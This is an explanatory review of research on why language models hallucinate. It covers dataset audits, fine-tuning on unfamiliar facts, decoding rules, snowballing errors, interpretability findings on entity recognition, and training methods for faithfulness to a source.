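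Two students with a background in linguistics compared 200 randomly chosen human replies from each dataset with their sources. They labelled a reply "entailment" if the source supported everything in it, "hallucination" if the source didn't support it, and "partial hallucination" if it mixed supported and unsupported material. They used "generic" for replies such as "Sounds good", and "uncooperative" for replies that the source supported but that didn't fit the conversation. For example, one speaker says they can't find a job and asks what the other does, and the other replies with a definition of marketing.

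The students agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 for Wizard of Wikipedia, 0.85 for CMU-DoG and 0.83 for TopicalChat, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Four crowd workers then labelled another 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, with a kappa of 0.75 on a subset that several of them judged. The students found unsupported material in 62.0% of replies and the crowd workers in 74.4%. The small size of the students' sample can't explain a gap that large, so the two groups probably used different standards for what counted as unsupported. Kappa would not show this difference because it measures agreement within each group.

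### What models trained on these replies produced

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned three models on each dataset, and the same two students labelled 200 replies from each. GPT-2 received the source and the conversation as one text. DoHA, built on the pretrained model BART, processes the two separately. CTRL is GPT-2 with added tokens that steer it towards objective, supported replies. The table gives percentages of replies, and most of the remaining replies in each row are generic.

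| Dataset | Replies from | Wholly unsupported | Partly unsupported | Total unsupported | Supported | Uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | People | 19.7 | 42.3 | 62.0 | 24.1 | 8.5 |
| | GPT-2 | 66.0 | 15.2 | 81.2 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| | DoHA | 39.6 | 28.9 | 68.5 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| | CTRL | 31.0 | 5.0 | 36.0 | 19.5 | 42.0 |
| CMU-DoG | People | 61.4 | 5.1 | 66.5 | 16.2 | 4.1 |
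| | GPT-2 | 75.5 | 6.0 | 81.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| | DoHA | 62.5 | 10.0 | 72.5 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| | CTRL | 62.5 | 4.5 | 67.0 | 13.5 | 17.0 |
| TopicalChat | People | 46.8 | 17.1 | 63.9 | 22.9 | 0.5 |
| | GPT-2 | 70.5 | 8.5 | 79.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| | DoHA | 53.0 | 25.0 | 78.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| | CTRL | 48.5 | 16.7 | 65.2 | 12.1 | 20.7 |

"Amplification" means that a model's replies contain unsupported material more often than the human replies it was trained on. For GPT-2 on Wizard of Wikipedia, the increase is 19.2 percentage points. The kind of reply changed even more, since people usually mixed the snippet with something of their own, while two thirds of GPT-2's replies had no support in the snippet.

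With 200 replies in each group, chance could produce a gap of about nine points. The evidence for amplification is therefore good for GPT-2 on all three datasets and for DoHA on TopicalChat, but weak for DoHA elsewhere. CTRL's rises of about one point on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat are small enough to be due to chance. The human replies also came from the training portion of each dataset and the model replies from the test portion, so the two groups answered different messages.

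CTRL's 36.0% on Wizard of Wikipedia is a large apparent improvement, but 42.0% of its replies were uncooperative, mostly because they copied long stretches of the snippet. For example, CTRL answered a question about its opinion of cinematography by copying the encyclopedia's definition.

Dziri and colleagues suggest four causes of amplification:

- During training, the model always continues a human's words, but in use it continues its own, so one slip can lead to more.
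- The training loss pushes the model to give every human reply a high probability, including the unsupported ones.
- Choosing words partly at random may pass over a correct reply that the model rated most probable.
- Pretraining on internet text may have left biases that fine-tuning does not remove.

They tested none of these, and they did not train a model on the same conversations with the unsupported material removed, which would have shown how much the data contributed. FaithDial, a corrected version of Wizard of Wikipedia, later made that comparison possible. The audit shows that the data contain a lot of unsupported material and that some models produce even more, but it does not show why.

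### "Over 60% hallucinated" does not mean over 60% false

The audit found that over 60% of the replies in these datasets are hallucinated. The label measures whether a reply is faithful to the text the worker received, not whether it is true, and the snippets in Wizard of Wikipedia average only 27 words. In a CMU-DoG conversation about *The Social Network*, one worker remarks that the film "even has Justin Timberlake in it". He is in the film, but the worker's passage does not mention him, so the reply counts as a hallucination.

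Opinions, feelings and personal experiences also count as hallucinations. They made up 50.9% of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat. That leaves roughly 30% of all Wizard of Wikipedia replies with other unsupported material, including facts and irrelevant questions. Nobody checked how many of the facts were true, so the share of false replies is unknown, but it is probably far below the 62% counted as hallucinations.

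The disclosures can still do harm as training data. A person who mentions a favourite film is presumably telling the truth. GPT-2 had learned this normal human way of making conversation, but when it got the question about cinematography, it falsely replied that it had "been doing the art of photography for over 15 years".

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning data can cause trouble even when every statement in it is true. Several researchers had suspected that training a model to state facts it did not learn in pretraining teaches it to make facts up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S model in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

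They first had to find out what the model knew. They used short questions built from Wikidata triples, such as "Where is Paris located?", and put each one to the model with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers drawn partly at random. This sorted the questions into four groups:

- **HighlyKnown** (24%): the most probable answer was right every time.
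- **MaybeKnown** (23%): the most probable answer was right some of the time.
- **WeaklyKnown** (17%): only randomly drawn answers were ever right.
- **Unknown** (36%): no answer was right.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of Unknown ones, and tested it on questions about other people, places and works. In this study, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question the model could answer before fine-tuning.

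The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the Unknown examples beforehand made almost no difference to accuracy. But after 50 passes the model had memorised all the training examples, and its accuracy was lower the more Unknown examples the data contained. The next table shows this for models fine-tuned on a single group.

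| Fine-tuned only on | All test questions: best stopping point | All test questions: 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions: best stopping point | HighlyKnown questions: 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Memorising Unknown facts caused the model to lose over 40% of the answers it had previously given most reliably. Training on MaybeKnown examples, rather than the ones the model knew best, gave the highest overall accuracy, apparently because it gave the model practice in producing facts it could recall only some of the time.

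A straight line fitted the results from the mixed training sets well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

where K and U are the known and Unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. The harm also reached kinds of question that were absent from the training data, though there the coefficient for U was only −3.0.

Early stopping avoids most of this damage. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to Unknown examples with "I don't know", in a training set that was half Unknown. At the best stopping point, the model answered only 58.7% of the test questions, but its accuracy on those was 61.8%, up from 43.0% with the original answers. Across all test questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong answers from 57% to about 22%. About 40 more passes through the training data barely changed these figures, whereas the model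 trained on the original answers dropped to 38.8% correct.

### A learned guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a fine-tuned model lacks the information to answer a question, it defaults to a "blind guess" learned from the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data.

Suppose that n fine-tuning questions are so unfamiliar that the model can't connect them to their answers s₁, …, sₙ. It can still lower its training loss by using one distribution P for all of them, chosen to minimise

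−(log P(s₁) + log P(s₂) + … + log P(sₙ))

The best P gives each answer its frequency among those n examples, so if every answer is a confidently stated name or date, the blind guess will be one too.

To test this, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one version of the data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while the answers to familiar questions were split equally among all four letters. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions drifted towards an even split between B and C. When the unfamiliar training examples also used all four letters equally, the predictions drifted towards an even split among the four.

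They repeated the experiment with trivia questions, labelling unfamiliar training examples "I don't know". The model then gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When, as a control, they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen examples, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. So the number of "I don't know" labels in the training data matters less than whether they are on questions the model can't answer.

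### Guessing or interference?

Gekhman and colleagues thought their model had probably learned a similar habit of answering without a basis. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the harm but disputed that explanation. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy held steady.

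They then invented up to a million places and trained the model to assign each one to a country. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A million name-like places cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the coded places never cut it by more than 4. If training on unknown facts taught a general habit of guessing, both kinds should have done similar harm. With 10,000 places, names that were part code fell in between. The loss was 2.1 points for pure codes, then 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 as the names became more natural.

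Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which the network links a vector k for each subject to a vector u for its answer. One training step on a new fact changes the score of answer y for an old subject by approximately

η × ⟨u_y, u_new − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the size of the training step, u_new is the vector of the new answer, and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions. Because the model represents Bergadena and Milan similarly, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. The representation of a code overlaps much less with Milan's, so the same step has little effect on Milan's scores.

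If interference is the cause, a model should be able to learn new facts without losing old ones. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, then penalised later training for moving the model's output probabilities away from the copy's. This "self-distillation" cut the drop on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a realistic set of instructions and replies, the drop from the peak was 7.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 with self-distillation. Even with ordinary fine-tuning, the model ended only 2.6 points below where it had started, so the damage from realistic data was fairly small.

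This is strong evidence for interference, but it doesn't refute Kang and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues measured whether a model retained facts it had already learned, whereas Kang and colleagues examined answers about things a model hadn't learned. A model could have both problems. A learned tendency to guess might also transfer mainly to questions that resemble the training examples, which would produce the same gradient from codes to names.

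Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the harm from fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts spreads to similar tasks, and that it spreads more through similar wording than through similar meaning. They taught a small Qwen model the biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned it on a reasoning task about people it had never seen. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words.

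Their results also make early stopping look less reliable. They fine-tuned on four kinds of fact: birth year, death year, university and field of study. When all the examples of one kind were unknown, accuracy on that kind fell by more than half after only three passes through the data. A few unknown examples did much more harm if the model saw no known examples of the same kind. So one kind of fact can be badly affected without this showing in the overall share of unknown facts, which Gekhman and colleagues varied.

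The old facts mostly seem to survive this damage. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts, then on known ones, which made up the last 20% of the data. Accuracy recovered almost to the level of a model trained only on known facts. The final stage did not include the test facts, so the model must still have stored them and lost only the ability to produce them. Dang and colleagues link this to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words. Training on unknown facts reduced the model's attention to the person's name in the question, and training on known facts restored it.

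*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) traced the damage in a much smaller model to the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately and store many of the associations between names and facts. Consistent with this, Kaplan and colleagues found that updating only the feed-forward layers did as much harm as updating the whole model, while updating only the attention layers did little harm but taught the model just 1% of the new facts. These results need not conflict with Dang and colleagues' finding, since what a model attends to depends partly on the output of earlier feed-forward layers.

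### Unknown claims in real conversations

Most of these experiments used short questions with one answer. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) instead checked the first reply in each of 3,468 conversations from OpenAssistant, a collection written online by volunteers and other contributors. They split the replies into single claims, wrote five questions about each claim that required knowledge, and had the pretrained model answer each question twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions produced an answer supporting it and at most two produced an answer contradicting it. By this test, Qwen 3 4B knew 79.4% of the claims. Ordinary fine-tuning on these conversations would therefore train it to state many things it could not reliably recall.

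To see whether this matters, Becker and colleagues made three versions of the data with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, but different shares of known claims. They fine-tuned a model on each version, asked it for biographies of 500 people, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The counts of unsupported claims below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Known claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
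|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,500 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,500 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,700 | 39.1% |

Compared with the 50% version, removing every unknown claim cut unsupported statements by more than half, but it also cut supported ones by over a third. Going from half unknown to all unknown changed the share supported very little, which does not fit the linear relationship Gekhman and colleagues reported. The 0% version also had shorter replies, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of unknown claims.

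All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one trained without unknown claims learned to refuse often. Kang and colleagues' account would predict this, because that model's training data paired missing knowledge only with refusals, while the data for the other two also paired it with confident claims.

Models can recall facts correctly and still make errors when using them. Hu and colleagues found that models sometimes named the wrong scientist even though they knew both relevant facts. Later training can also change how many of a model's claims are supported. Becker and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published a copy after each training stage. The share of supported claims in its biographies rose from 30.7% after fine-tuning to 51.8% after reinforcement learning, while refusals rose from 9 to 229. Some developers also screen the fine-tuning data.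 According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched the fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 to what the model had learned in pretraining.

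## How errors enter while a reply is being written

GPT-2 generated the false claim that Roald Dahl "also wrote The Time Machine and The Invisible Man". The reply was correct up to the word "wrote". A title had to come next. The model had assigned a probability to every candidate, and the title that appeared depended on the decoding rule.

### Picking the next word

Four decoding rules are common:

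- *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable next word.
- *Beam search* keeps several partial replies at once, extends each of them, and retains the ones that are most probable as a whole.
- *Top-k sampling* draws at random from the k most probable words, favouring the more probable ones.
- *Nucleus sampling* draws in the same way from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.5 or 0.9.

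Suppose each title is a single word, and the model gives *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* a probability of 45%, *The BFG* 20%, *Matilda* 15% and *The Time Machine* 12%. Many other titles share the remaining 8%. Greedy decoding picks *Charlie*. Nucleus sampling at 0.5 draws from *Charlie* and *The BFG*, which together pass 50%. At 0.9 it draws from all four named titles and picks *The Time Machine* 13% of the time. Top-k sampling with k = 20 draws from those four and sixteen of the unlikely titles.

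Dziri and colleagues compared these rules on GPT-2 after fine-tuning it on the OpenDialKG conversations. They took 300 replies from each of five settings, and three paid annotators checked each reply against the conversation and its triples. Das and colleagues repeated the comparison with 200 replies from each of four settings and two annotators per reply, and discarded 21% of the annotators' work as poor. The table gives percentages of replies.

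| Decoding rule | Dziri: hallucinated | Dziri: extrinsic only | Das: hallucinated | Das: extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 21.3 | 17.7 | 21.1 | 18.8 |
| Beam search | 25.7 | 18.3 | 20.6 | 17.1 |
| Nucleus 0.9 | 31.7 | 25.3 | 31.6 | 26.6 |
| Nucleus 0.5 | 33.0 | 23.3 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Top-k (k = 20) | 40.3 | 28.3 | not tested | not tested |

Extrinsic errors, which add something absent from the source, made up at least 70% of the hallucinated replies under every decoding rule. With samples of this size, two rules could differ by about 7 points in the first study and 9 in the second by chance. The studies therefore give good evidence that random sampling adds errors, but they don't show whether greedy decoding or beam search produces fewer. Dziri and colleagues suggest that when GPT-2 has the relevant triples, it often gives the highest probability to a correct reply, so any rule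 that departs from the most probable choice makes errors more likely.

The two nucleus settings don't fit this explanation well, so randomness is only a rough guide to how many errors to expect. A total of 0.5 admits fewer words than 0.9 and should give results closer to greedy decoding, yet both studies found slightly more errors at 0.5. This difference is small enough to be chance, but nucleus 0.5 was also 12 to 16 points worse than greedy decoding, which is too large a gap to be chance. Dziri and colleagues also propose that varied replies contain more errors because fewer of them are safe, generic remarks. That doesn't explain the result either, since nucleus 0.5 produced more generic replies than nucleus 0.9 (7.0% against 3.7%) as well as more hallucinated ones.

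With greedy decoding, about a fifth of replies were still hallucinated. These errors came from the model's own top choices, and the training conversations are a likely cause. Dziri and colleagues found that 54.8% of the replies in OpenDialKG mention a name that has no support in the conversation or within one hop in the graph.

### How one false statement leads to more

A model writes each word based on the words it has already written, so an early error can affect everything after it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, report that GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not a prime number and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. In fact, 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When asked separately, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

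Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 yes/no questions of each of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of 12 one-way flights connects two cities. ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 opened with "yes" or "no" in over 95% of their replies. A model does only a limited amount of computation before each word, and the researchers chose questions they expected to need more. The opening word was therefore often wrong, and no true explanation could then support it.

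Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model, in a new session, about the false claim in each explanation. Averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The evidence from prime numbers is weaker than that from flights and senators, because a model that tended to answer "no" would deny both that 9677 is prime and that 13 divides it. On flights and senators, the models first answered "yes" and then rejected their own supporting claim, which a constant tendency towards one answer can't explain.

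Changing the decoding rule hardly helped. *Temperature* is a setting that controls how often less probable words appear, and a temperature of 0 is the same as greedy decoding. Raising it from 0 to 0.9 only reduced GPT-4's average error rate from 83% to 82%. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question, which encourages the model to reason before it commits to an answer, made a much bigger difference:

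| Questions | ChatGPT wrong, direct | ChatGPT wrong, step by step | GPT-4 wrong, direct | GPT-4 wrong, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82.0% | 27.8% | 88.4% | 4.2% |
| Prime numbers | 67.8% | 0.4% | 74.8% | 7.4% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 0% | 87.0% | 0% |

Errors could still build up within the reasoning. In one reply, ChatGPT said a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, then listed a made-up third flight. When GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, it could recognise about 95% of its false claims in a separate session. Many current chatbots reason before they answer, so the yes/no version of this failure is probably rarer now, but errors can still spread through longer replies and conversations.

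A chatbot's earlier replies are part of its input, so errors can carry over into later ones. In Das and colleagues' study, about 4% of replies under each decoding rule contained an error that the annotators linked to a hallucinated name earlier in the conversation. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, five models answered wrongly 35% to 44% of the time after a wrong answer and 6% to 22% after a correct one. Part of that gap must come from the questions, because a patient with an unusual condition may get several wrong answers in a row even if none of them influences the next.

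Deliberately inserting errors gives better evidence of cause than working backwards from wrong answers. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) inserted errors and found that those relevant to the final question did the most damage. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) instead worked backwards from wrong final answers in multi-turn conversations, and attributed over 70% of them, and up to 90% in some cases, to earlier replies. However, GPT-4o made those attributions, and a plausible explanation of where a conversation went wrong is easier to produce than a correct one.

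*HalluHard* (2026) tracks one kind of carried-over error by counting incorrect references from a chatbot's first reply that reappear in later ones. A user may take the repetition as confirmation, although the second mention may be based only on the first. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback, but can often fix an error once they are told where it is. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in finding the error.

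### Familiar names and missing facts

Snowballing explains how errors multiply, but not why a model starts answering when it lacks the fact. Part of the reason may be how the model processes a name in the question before it writes the first word.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this in two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and reproduced their main findings in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

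At each word, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers, x. Ferrando and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that approximates this list as a sum of *features*:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a feature's fixed pattern of numbers, each a measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant. For any one word, nearly all the a's are zero, so researchers can study the few active features one by one.

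For each feature, they compared how often it was active on known names and on unknown ones. Some features were active almost exclusively on one group, and the best of them showed this pattern for all four types of name. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

To see whether these features affect what the model writes, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a feature's pattern to the internal state:

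x_new = x + α × d

where α sets the strength. They tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question. Strengthening the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often. For example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but with the known-name feature strengthened it made up an answer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama.

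The researchers had found these features with autoencoders trained on the pretrained model, before any fine-tuning for chat. That suggests the pretrained model could already tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and fine-tuning connected this existing signal to replies such as "I don't have access to that information". The unknown-name feature also reduced the model's attention to the name, even for known names. Dang and colleagues similarly found that training on unknown facts reduced attention to the person's name in a question.

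*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others as the model processed a question. One group of features promotes replies such as "I apologize, but I cannot find a definitive record". The chat format activates this group, so the model declines by default. Features for familiar people and known answers suppress the group.

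The main example compares Michael Jordan with Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. When asked which sport Jordan plays, Claude answers "Basketball", because features linked to his name suppress its default of declining to answer. Nothing suppresses that default for Batkin, so Claude declines. Without the chat format, the same model continues the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features in the chat version, Claude named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess.

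This default can fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined. Several of the known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to name a paper for him too. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) concludes that recognising a name can switch off the default even if the model doesn't know the fact requested. If so, a model should abstain most reliably about people it has never come across, and least reliably when it recognises a person's name but has learned little about them.

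This is good evidence that such a mechanism exists, but much weaker evidence about how many hallucinations it causes. The Karpathy reply is a single case, and the researchers chose examples where their method worked. Activating the unknown-name features unexpectedly failed to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, although a similar intervention made Gemma 2 2B decline questions about well-known names. The changes that worked in Claude had to be much larger than the features' normal activity. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

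A feature for familiar names also doesn't show whether the model will get a particular answer right. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for a separate signal of uncertainty in the chat version of an earlier Gemma 2B model, just before it began its reply. They found a feature that is also active on phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation". Given one correct and one incorrect answer, this feature alone would identify the incorrect one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the model's internal state contains some information about whether its answer will be wrong before it writes the first word, even when it goes on to answer.

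### Errors despite knowing the answer

A model can also give a wrong answer to a question it usually answers correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on two large sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They counted any answer that differed from the answer key as a hallucination.

They first tested which questions each model could answer. Each question came with three worked examples, and the model answered it six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with some randomness. A question counted as known if all six answers matched the key and unknown if none did. About 66% of the TriviaQA questions and 32% of the Natural Questions were known, and fewer than 6% fell in between.

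They then asked the known questions again with different introductions, none of which contained false information about the answer. Some told the model to be truthful, and others imitated a hesitant user or gave the kind of careful instructions that prompting guides recommend. Another described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test that they only needed to pass, and contained deliberate typing errors. With these introductions, the models got 4% to 6% of the known questions from TriviaQA wrong, and 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions. For example, Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

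These figures depend on a fairly lenient test of knowledge. Five of the six answers used a low level of randomness, so they would often repeat the model's most probable answer. The new introductions also came with one worked example instead of three, which may itself have caused some of the errors. The errors were quite sensitive to wording. For any two kinds of introduction, only 29% to 47% of the questions that a model got wrong under either one were wrong under both. So "known" here means only that the model could produce the answer reliably with one form of prompt.

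Simhi and colleagues tested whether the models had the facts by altering the models' internal states. They calculated the average difference between the states for correct answers and those for wrong ones, then added a multiple of that difference to the model's states as it answered. This adds no facts, so it should help mainly when the model already has the right answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. The gap supports their distinction, although most errors on known questions remained.

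Larger models may make a larger share of their errors this way because they have stored more facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) analysed four million responses from 13 models and estimated that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts in the test, but often failed to recall them when asked. Storing more information would therefore not remove many errors about the facts tested, though these results are weak evidence about facts too obscure to be in the test.

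The right remedy depends on whether the model lacks the fact or fails to recall it. If a model never learned someone's birthday, more reasoning will not recover it, and the model must either look it up or abstain. If the model has the fact but fails to recall it, abstaining gives up an answer it could have got right, and extra reasoning can help. Calderon and colleagues found that extra reasoning recovered a substantial share of the facts that models had failed to recall. Hu and colleagues saw mixed results on their questions about pairs of scientists. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate fell from 24% to 6%, but GPT-5.2's only fell from 12% to 10%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose slightly, from 2.5% to 3.1%.

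Uncertainty is also a less dependable warning of error when the model has the fact. In Simhi and colleagues' study, 9% to 43% of the errors on questions whose answers the model had came with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. A system that abstains only when certainty is low would still give these wrong answers. Detectors that use the model's internal state caught more of them, especially after training on extra examples of confident errors, but still missed many.

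Outside evidence can help with both kinds of error. Hu and colleagues tested several detectors on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to their scientist questions. Given one right and one wrong answer, detectors based on the model's uncertainty would pick out the wrong one only 53% to 58% of the time. A checker that compared the answers with full profiles of both scientists would do so 99% of the time. Looking things up is therefore useful even for facts the model has stored, if the system can find the right source.

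## Training a model to keep to its source

Giving a chatbot the right document only helps if its reply keeps to that document. GPT-2 often strayed from the source information even when its input included the relevant triples. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers tried several changes to how knowledge-grounded dialogue models were trained. They mostly used fairly small models and Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of conversations based on short snippets.

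### Control tokens

Some replies in Wizard of Wikipedia report what the snippet says, while others share opinions or personal stories. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, kept all of them but labelled each one so that a model could learn the difference. A program assigned three labels:

- **Objectivity:** whether the reply avoids "I", "my" and other first-person singular words.
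- **Word overlap:** whether the share of the reply's words that also appear in the snippet is low, medium or high.
- **Entailment:** whether a separate classifier predicts that the reply follows from the snippet.

The labels enter the model as special "control tokens" in front of the snippet e and the conversation x. If c stands for these tokens and y₁, …, yₙ are the words of the human reply, the training loss is

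−(1/n) × Σ log P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x, e, c)

This is the usual fine-tuning loss with c added. The model learns what kind of reply tends to follow each token. When the model is used, the tokens are always set to objective, high overlap and entailed.

Raters scored 100 replies from each version of T5, a pretrained model from Google, on a scale from 1 to 5. The tokens raised faithfulness from 3.66 to 4.64 and objectivity from 2.82 to 4.53, while relevance to the conversation fell from 4.84 to 4.66. As an example of lost relevance, when a user said that poor balance made even riding a bike hard, GPT-2 with tokens replied that unicycles "have also been used in activities similar to mountain biking". This drawback looked much larger in the audit by Dziri and colleagues, where 42% of such a model's replies on this dataset were uncooperative.

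Rashkin and colleagues recovered most of the lost relevance by also sampling up to ten replies and stopping at the first that passed all three tests. Relevance rose to 4.82 and faithfulness fell to 4.42, but each reply took more computation.

The tokens may matter less than the training data they identify. In an appendix, Rashkin and colleagues report training T5 without tokens on only the 12,000 or so human replies that passed all three tests, about a sixth of the total. On familiar topics, 92% of this model's replies passed the entailment classifier, compared with 89% for T5 with tokens and 45% for plain T5. The main advantage of tokens is that a developer can change them to let the same model chat informally.

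### Cleaned conversations

Discarding unsupported replies leaves gaps in conversations. In *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) instead paid ten trained crowd workers to correct the replies. The workers compared each wizard reply with its snippet and replaced anything unsupported with information from the snippet, in their own words. If the snippet didn't answer the apprentice's question, they had to make the wizard admit this and offer something related. They also improved replies that were generic or didn't address what the apprentice said, and changed the apprentice's next message if it no longer made sense.

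In one conversation, the apprentice asks whether the wizard surfs. The original wizard says it loves to surf, but the corrected one explains that it is a virtual bot and can't surf, then describes what surfers do.

FaithDial contains 5,649 conversations with 50,761 messages. The workers first labelled 71.4% of the wizard's replies as hallucinated and 20.9% as faithful. They then edited 84.7% of the wizard's replies and 28.1% of the apprentice's messages. Three new workers judged 500 edited replies and found 94.4% faithful and 5.6% hallucinated. The main cost was labour, at about $17 an hour, and the limited budget covered corrections to only part of the original training set.

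Human raters found hallucinations in 55.8% of T5's replies when it was trained on the original data, and in 23.2% when it was trained on the corrected conversations in FaithDial. Supported replies also became more cooperative (from 2.97 to 3.63 out of 4) and more engaging (from 1.72 to 2.33). On messages from the original Wizard of Wikipedia test set, the hallucination rate fell from 48.0% to 24.2%.

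The earlier audit could not show how much the training data contributed to hallucination, and this comparison suggests that the data contributed a lot. But the model's replies still contained hallucinations about four times as often as the replies it was trained on, so unsupported examples are not the only cause.

The benefit partly carried over to other datasets. On TopicalChat, T5 trained on FaithDial hallucinated in 41.0% of replies, compared with 71.4% for T5 trained on TopicalChat itself. On CMU-DoG, the figures were 48.4% and 68.4%. On both datasets, the FaithDial model was somewhat less cooperative.

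### Contrastive training

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model good replies, while contrastive training also shows it bad ones and teaches it to tell the two apart. Adding a contrastive loss to T5's training on FaithDial cut hallucinations further, from 23.2% to 19.9%. That loss compares whole replies, although often only a name or a date is wrong.

*Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduces MixCL, a method that works on shorter spans. Its BART-based model must reply from memory, without a snippet, so MixCL targets factuality more than faithfulness.

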